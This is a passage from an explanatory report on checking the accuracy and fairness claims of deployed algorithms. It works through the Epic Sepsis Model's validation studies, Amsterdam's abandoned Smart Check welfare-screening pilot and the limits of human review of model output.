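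The hardest obstacle is that the people who make a claim often don't have the data to test it. A software company declares the accuracy of its program for ranking job applicants, but the supermarket that uses it holds the applications, interview records and hiring decisions, and may have legal or commercial reasons to keep them private. Buyers could deal with some of this by contract. *Beyond the Questionnaire* suggests that British public bodies ask suppliers for access to raw logs, a record of every change of model version and regular monitoring reports in a standard form. That helps a buyer check a supplier, but a supplier that wants to check its own claim needs data from every customer. US bank supervisors, who expect banks to compare their models' forecasts with actual outcomes, have an easier task because a bank usually runs the model and records the outcomes itself.

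## A sepsis warning system: accuracy reported by the developer and accuracy in hospitals

A hospital is better placed than most buyers to check a developer's accuracy claim, because it has both the model's scores and a record of what happened to each patient. Yet hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone published an independent check. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes.

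Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that many of these hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model within that software to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, using data already in the record, including orders for antibiotics. Clinicians get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

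Epic developed the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations and supplied it to every customer with the same fixed weights. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The data came from real patients, but in other hospitals, so for a new customer the figure was modelled assurance.

### What the accuracy figures mean

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing.

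Suppose a ward has ten patients, two of whom develop sepsis. Their highest scores are 9 and 4. The other eight patients score 8, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a septic patient with a non-septic one, and the septic patient has the higher score in 14 of them:

AUROC = 14/16 ≈ 0.88.

With a threshold of 6, the ward gets three alerts, for the patients scoring 9, 8 and 7. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients who trigger an alert, here 1 of 2, or 50%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are for septic patients, here 1 of 3, or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch both septic patients but double the number of alerts to six.

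A model can therefore rank patients well and still produce mostly false alerts, especially where sepsis is rare.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined the scores it had produced for 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

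The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the stays that involved sepsis. Of the flagged stays, 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that each hospital needs to tune the threshold to its users. But the threshold they chose, 6, was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine used it for its own alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

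The company also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 septic patients who did not get antibiotics in time and might otherwise have been missed. This is a better argument, because alerts are meant to help such patients. However, they accounted for only one in 38 of the hospital stays the model flagged.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified septic patients from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the clinically meaningful one, but did not think its analysis was wrong. A later study that also used diagnostic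 codes found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range.

The model was also less accurate than Epic reported in hospitals other than Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 11 results for the first version and got an AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, wholly below Epic's range. The evidence is narrower than the 11 results suggest, because two are from Michigan and the other nine are from a single study of one hospital network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. In that network, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

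### Scores that echo the doctor's suspicion

An alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor has worked out what is wrong. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 1:00 and order blood cultures and antibiotics. At 1:20 the model recalculates its score using the antibiotic order, and the score rises above the alert threshold. At 1:55 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. If a validation counts every score before 1:55, the model appears to have given 35 minutes' warning, although the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contain information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

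In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They scored the first version three times, with different cut-offs, on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

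| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians were acting | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

For the same patients, the model's accuracy can be strong, weak or no better than guessing, depending on the cutoff time researchers set for the predictions they evaluate. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicions of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

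Epic's model may also have done worse early in a stay because any model has less data then. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off back to before treatment, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. So a good part of the fall in Epic's model probably came from having less data, and only the rest suggests that it relied on what doctors had already done. The cause hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts, because the model could not identify septic patients before the doctors did.

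### The revised model

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it began work on a new model in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared. It released version 2 in 2022. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that the revision addressed the main criticisms. Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders, and replaced its definition of sepsis onset with Sepsis-3, a more widely accepted international definition. Researchers usually apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records by looking for a culture and antibiotics ordered close together, plus signs of failing organs.

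Three studies cover version 2 in six health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed four systems after they switched to version 2. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at Mass General Brigham in New England without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used scores from Tufts Medicine in the Boston area that were also hidden from clinicians.

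| Health system | Encounters | Trained on local data? | AUROC | PPV at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | Yes | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | Yes | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | Yes | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | Yes | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

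Epic's own tests of version 2 had given AUROCs of roughly 0.83 to 0.88, so this time the hospital results broadly matched the developer's. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 in all four health systems where Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in those systems, so it reached the accuracy Epic had reported for it in at least one of them.

Most alerts are still false. Even in Oregon, which had the best PPV, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may catch a very different share of its cases.

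The sensitivity figures also leave some patients out. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a basic blood count is not yet available, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that window. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (0.6 × 0.7), not 60%.

Version 2 does much better than its predecessor on timing. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy before treatment, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with that. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test clinicians use when they suspect sepsis. In the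 earlier Michigan timing study, lactate was the most common first sign that clinicians were acting. But another measure of accuracy rose at the same cut-off, so the mix of patients may have changed too.

The definition of sepsis is also still partly circular. Under Sepsis-3 as these studies apply it, a patient whose infection nobody treats doesn't count as septic, so an alert for that patient counts as false. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which then help to confirm the alert. This second effect is probably small, because sepsis rates did not change at the four sites that switched to version 2, and AUROCs were similar in the silent runs, where alerts could not influence treatment.

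The definition may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In the survey *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Clinicians may spot sepsis sooner in a written account than on a busy ward. Even so, a warning two hours before the formal onset, the median at Emory, may not be early by a doctor's standards.

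All the figures in the table count a patient's whole stay as one case and use the highest relevant score. But clinicians have to respond to individual alerts, and a patient at Michigan typically had 93 scores during a stay. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the Tufts scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with six when they counted by patient. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce alert overload, lowered the AUROC to 0.53 because an early false alert could mute a later correct one.

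The other two studies found a smaller drop in accuracy when they evaluated each score separately. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was still 0.84 over an eight-hour horizon. Tufts used the version without local training and averaged its results differently, and we can't tell from the studies which of these explains the gap.

### Effects on patients

*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic answered the timing study by pointing to hospitals that had used the model and published benefits for patients. Accuracy and benefit are separate claims. A mediocre model could help if it makes a busy team recheck a patient at the right moment, while staff could ignore an accurate one, in which case it would achieve nothing.

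The best-designed evidence comes from MetroHealth's emergency department, where researchers ran a randomised trial of version 1, published in 2022. Alerts went to clinicians and pharmacists, and patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's representative stressed that MetroHealth had validated the model before trying it live, with a planned response to each alert. Version 1 was also more accurate at MetroHealth than at Michigan, with an AUROC of 0.77 in a 2025 validation in MetroHealth's emergency department, compared with Michigan's 0.63. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 in the same validation.

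Another hospital study reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis after alerts based on version 1 were introduced. It compared patients treated before and after the change, using billing codes to identify those with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues warn that such a comparison can mislead, because staff who are watching for sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 septic patients die in the first year. In the second year, the hospital records 100 similar cases plus 50 mild ones that it would previously have missed. If 20 patients die again, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the number of deaths is unchanged.

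The largest reported benefit was for a different tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. A prospective study covered about 591,000 encounters at five hospitals. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, prompt responses to the alerts were associated with an 18.7% relative reduction in mortality. The comparison was not randomised, so part of the difference may reflect which patients and wards got a quick response.

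No comparable result exists yet for version 2 of Epic's model. Wong et al. and Dutta et al. both call for research on whether it improves outcomes.

### Why the gap stayed open

Three years passed between the release of the first version and the Michigan study. Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency", and they could read the documentation. But because the model was proprietary, a researcher without access to a hospital that used it could neither run it nor see how Epic had defined sepsis.

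Hospitals could have run their own checks, but no rule required them to, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without any internal validation. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* points out that nobody had to file a central report when a patient missed out on proper care because of faulty AI. Many doctors learned to ignore the alerts, and some hospitals switched them off. If a hospital did so without telling anyone, other hospitals had no evidence of the problem.

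Even a hospital that did measure accuracy could not easily compare its result with Epic's, because there is no single definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same patients and scores. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (AUROC 0.89), 3,881 under a definition used for public health surveillance (0.85) and 2,366 under one based on federal quality reporting (0.94). A developer and a hospital that use different definitions can therefore report different accuracy even if neither has made a mistake.

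Hospitals have also been slow to act on better evidence. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### What US regulators require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt. Whether a sepsis alert is exempt has become less clear. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance and, according to the National Law Review, removed most of the wording that automatically classified software for time-critical decisions as a device. Such wording remains in at least one place, possibly by oversight. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, reads the new guidance as still treating time-critical alarms, including sepsis alerts, as devices.

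The FDA has a dedicated device class for sepsis software submitted to it. In April 2026 it cleared a product in this class from Bayesian Health, the company that markets the Johns Hopkins technology, because it considered the product substantially equivalent to a device already on the market (FDA, 2026). The validation data submitted for the product covered 7,732 encounters. According to the clearance, it has not been validated for children, maternity patients, unstabilised trauma patients or people within 90 minutes of surgery, and clinicians may use it only as one source of information among others.

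This gives a buyer more assurance than Epic's customers had in 2018, because a regulator has reviewed the evidence and stated some of its limits. But clearance does not require a hospital to repeat the measurement on its own patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital adopting Epic's model do so, and Patel and colleagues advise running any such tool silently first.

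## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: fair in testing, biased in the pilot

Amsterdam's city government built a model called Smart Check to screen applications for welfare benefits. The city tested the model for bias, corrected some of what it found and then piloted the model on real applicants. Because the city both developed and used Smart Check, it held both the test results and the data from live use. The model looked fair after the correction, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The city abandoned it in November 2023.

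Most of the public evidence comes from journalists. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published a technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and a story with two other outlets, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The story attributes the city's caution to a national scandal. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles for child care benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

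### How the model worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. The city designed Smart Check to take over the first screening. Staff would still investigate the applications it flagged and make the final decision.

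Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each feature. It added up the curves' outputs and converted the sum into a score between 0 and 1, so staff could see how much each feature contributed. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity.

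The city wanted the model to investigate fewer applicants but reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and outperform caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the purpose was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

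The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from the judgements of the same caseworkers it was supposed to improve on. If those caseworkers had wrongly found fault with one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. The city also admitted that the label it used, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation.

### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports published results for the city's first model, broken down by nationality. Converted into people per 1,000 applicants in each group, they look like this:

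| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

There are at least four ways to compare the two columns. All four concern who gets flagged, but they divide by different totals.

| Measure | What has to be equal across groups | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
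|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants the model flags | 346/1,000 = 35% | 531/1,000 = 53% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who are wrongly flagged | 137/346 = 40% | 177/531 = 33% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants who are wrongly flagged | 137/1,000 = 14% | 177/1,000 = 18% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants not worth investigating who are wrongly flagged | 137/530 = 26% | 177/403 = 44% |

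The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because its flags on them are more often wrong. It looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the other three metrics. The gap is widest for the false positive rate. Among applicants who have done nothing to merit an investigation, the model flags 44% of those who are non-Dutch and 26% of those who are Dutch.

The city chose false positive share because it reasoned that an investigation without good cause harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. False positive share is also easier to calculate than a false positive rate, because investigators only need to check the people the model flags. For a false positive rate, they would also have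 to establish how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

The choice has a cost, which follows from a simple identity. Let *r* be the share of a group that is worth investigating. Then

false positive share = (1 − *r*) × false positive rate.

In the figures above, *r* is 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the model had been perfectly fair by the city's measure, wrongly flagging 15% of each group. The false positive rates would be 0.15/0.53, or 28%, for Dutch applicants and 0.15/0.40, or 37%, for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in their application would still be more likely to be investigated.

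When *r* differs between groups, the four measures therefore cannot all be equal unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Even a model that made no errors would flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other, and so fail statistical parity. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing one kind of bias is "mathematically guaranteed" to increase another.

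The law also does not settle which measure to use. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such quantitative methods match the legal test for discrimination.

### The check on past applications

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This "pre-pilot" was close to a silent run, except that the applications were not live.

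The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, being more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it was supposed to improve.

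### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. It tried reweighting, a technique that makes some training cases count for more than others. The standard method, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe, gives each case the weight

expected share of such cases ÷ observed share of such cases,

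where the expected share is what the data would contain if group and outcome were unrelated. For example, take 100 training cases, 50 from each group, in which caseworkers labelled 30 of the non-Western cases and 20 of the Western cases as worth investigating. If group and outcome were unrelated, there would be 25 in each group. So each of the 30 gets a weight of 25/30, or 0.83, and each of the 20 gets 25/20, or 1.25. The cases not worth investigating get the reverse treatment. After weighting, the two groups look equally suspicious in the training data.

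Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions, and the correction seemed to work. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests indicated that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

The city's reweighting adjusted only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city missed the effect on parents because its bias analysis left out whether applicants had children.

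The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. In spring 2023 the city entered Smart Check in the national register of government algorithms. In that entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. Both were modelled claims. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use, but the entry still includes both claims and omits the pilot results that contradict them.

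### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran every incoming application through the model from June to August 2023, though the register lists the dates as April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model missed all three aims. It flagged more people for investigation, not fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

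The two journalistic accounts disagree about how closely the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. In the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. In the technical analysis, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register may explain the difference, because it describes an employee checking each application the model had flagged. This check can catch a wrong flag but does not show which applications a caseworker working alone would have flagged.

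In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating.

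### Why the model flagged too many people

The excess of investigations probably arose because the training cases came from people caseworkers had already decided to investigate. Caseworkers had therefore labelled more than half of those cases as investigation-worthy, whereas in ordinary use they flagged only about 7% of people.

Suppose a model catches 60% of the applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Among 1,000 training cases, half of them worth investigating, it makes 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. Among 1,000 ordinary applications, 70 of them worth investigating, the same model makes 42 correct flags and 186 wrong ones. It flags 228 applications where caseworkers would have flagged 70, and about four in five of its flags are wrong.

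The threshold of 0.56 also means something different in the two settings. If half the training cases were worth investigating and the scores were accurate for them, a score of 0.56 meant odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. With only 7% worth investigating, those odds shrink by a factor of 0.07/0.93:

1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096, or a probability of about 9%.

The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only applicants with at least a 56% chance of being worth investigating. This figure is rough because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and they will have missed some cases. The real shift was probably smaller, because the pilot's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. But a shift in this direction fits what happened. A test on a random sample of ordinary applications could have revealed the problem before the pilot.

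Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the over-flagging by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the model would then have missed more applications with errors.

### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has explained the reversal. The change in base rate does not account for it, and on its own would probably have had the opposite effect. The corrected model in the earlier example wrongly flags 15% of each group, with false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates stayed the same and the share worth investigating fell to 7% in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch applicants, and the original bias against non-Dutch applicants would return.

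Reweighting is an obvious possible cause of the bias in the pilot, because it can move errors from one group to another. Ionescu and colleagues tested it on 3,000 rounds of simulated data. When a minority group had the higher rate of true cases, reweighting raised the share of that group's true cases that the model missed from 31% to 37%, while overall accuracy barely changed. One type of model had almost no gap between the groups before reweighting, which created a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction.

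But these simulations measured missed cases, not wrong flags, and the simulated models had access to each person's group, which Smart Check did not. Reweighting could change Smart Check's treatment of non-Western applicants only through features that correlated with nationality, such as, perhaps, the number of addresses. If those correlations were different among summer 2023 applicants, a correction that balanced the groups in the test data could have overcorrected in the pilot. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

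The investigators' judgements may also have affected the result. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator finds nothing to justify it. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants. The pilot results may support this explanation, because they showed the same pattern as the old caseworker process, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals.

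The reversal may also be partly chance. Neither journalistic account gives a margin of error, and 1,600 applications is not many for this purpose. Suppose half the applicants were women. How much weight the 22% difference can bear then depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged:

| Share of men wrongly flagged | Men (of 800) | Women (of 800) | 95% interval for women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
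| 5% | 40 | 49 | 18% less likely to 84% more likely |
| 10% | 80 | 98 | 7% less likely to 62% more likely |
| 20% | 160 | 195 | 1% more likely to 47% more likely |

The data in the first two rows are compatible with no bias against women. Under the old process, caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, so they wrongly flagged roughly 4%. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, but chance could explain the difference between men and women unless the model wrongly flagged nearly a fifth of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports has released the counts, so anyone can replace these assumed shares with the real ones. Chance is a weaker explanation for the whole pattern, because the bias reversed for most of the groups in the analysis, although those groups overlap.

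The pilot was too small to prove that the model was biased, but stopping it was not a mistake, because the city needed to show that the model was fair and the pilot was too small to prove that too. If the true shares were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, the city would need about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pilot's pace, that would take about a year, which is the extra time de Koning wanted. During that year, people would have faced investigations based on a model that might be discriminating against them.

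### What the journalists could check

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an unusual workaround for the data protection law that barred the city from sharing applicants' records. The journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The totals covered eight demographic categories, three data sets (training, pre-pilot and pilot) and the model before and after reweighting.

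The city could have returned wrong or invented numbers, though the journalists saw no sign of this and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error, although the conclusions were substantively the same.

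Totals by sex and by nationality also cannot show how the model treated, for example, women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants as a whole but still leave migrant women worse off.

### Whether the city should have started

Amsterdam deserves credit for measuring in live use the fairness it had claimed, and for acting on a bad result. By comparison, an employer subject to New York's bias audits can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency,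 finds that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still relatively rare. Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and documents as soon as they asked, when it still expected the model to succeed.

The weak point was deciding what result would be good enough. The city monitored bias and effectiveness, but the published accounts mention no failure threshold set in advance for either. In autumn 2023, independent auditors raised a similar issue in a review of the city's algorithms in general. They urged the executive to discuss with the council how much certainty the city should seek when trying to rule out bias. The executive agreed to do so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), but also defended algorithms by arguing that well-designed ones can be more objective than caseworkers.

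Critics think no threshold could have made the project acceptable. The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. The model looked for errors as well as fraud, so 3% understates what it could have found, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. De Zwart considered it illegitimate to judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, however well the city tested the model. He suggested an algorithm that would find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

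That objection concerns whether a city may profile applicants at all, which a fairness test cannot settle. Amnesty International takes a similar position and called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by governments. Reporting on that call in *Amnesty International*, van Trigt (2026) adds that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms are effective, a point governments could test. Smart Check is one of the few cases with evidence about effectiveness, and it did no better than the caseworkers. It cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

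Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that when the city stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

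## Human review: assumed to catch errors, seldom tested

During Amsterdam's pilot, an employee checked each application that Smart Check had flagged. Many organisations similarly rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes before anyone acts on its output. Saying that a person checks the output is incomplete as an assurance claim, because it would be true whether the reviewer caught 90% of errors or 10%.

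Analysts who need to know how often human reviewers correct errors may have to assume a rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how AI could help find payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Its standard scenario assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. Further simulations at 60% and 100% show how much the results depend on this assumption, but they don't establish which rate is right. Establishing that would require giving reviewers cases with known errors and counting how many they correct.

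### What a reviewer has to do

The online pharmacy's pharmacist can stop a wrong dose only under four conditions, and the pharmacy can measure each of them.

| Condition | What the pharmacy could measure |
|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the case | Share of wrong doses that reach the pharmacist before the customer |
| The reviewer has time and information | Seconds per answer, and how often the screen shows the customer's age, weight and other medicines |
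| The reviewer detects the error | Share of the wrong doses seen that the pharmacist notices |
| The reviewer can and will overrule | Share of the wrong doses noticed that the pharmacist blocks |

Time and information affect the detection rate, so the share of wrong doses that the pharmacist stops is the product of the other three figures. If 80% of wrong doses reach the pharmacist, who notices half of those and blocks 90% of the ones noticed, the result is

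0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 36%.

These shares can validly be multiplied, unlike the 90% rates in the earlier example of three controls, because each is calculated only from the cases left after the previous step.

Any of these conditions can fail without anyone noticing. If the chatbot passes on only its low-confidence answers, the pharmacist never sees its high-confidence mistakes. Similarly, staff who assist robotaxis remotely miss a car's high-confidence mistakes when they see only the situations in which it requests help. A pharmacist may also notice an odd dose and let it through because the queue is long and the software is usually right.

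How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on how much they can check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, which is easier to control than a person. The reviewer looked for one wrong figure planted in each draft about three companies' quarterly accounts. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the companies' statements, and all of them when it could look up nine. People may use extra time less well, but having too little time would still limit how much they can check.

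### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveys 41 policies that let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. This condition protects the public only if overseers can recognise and correct bad output, and Green finds that the evidence suggests they often cannot. The requirement may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the results. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is open to the same criticism because it does not require reviewers to be tested.

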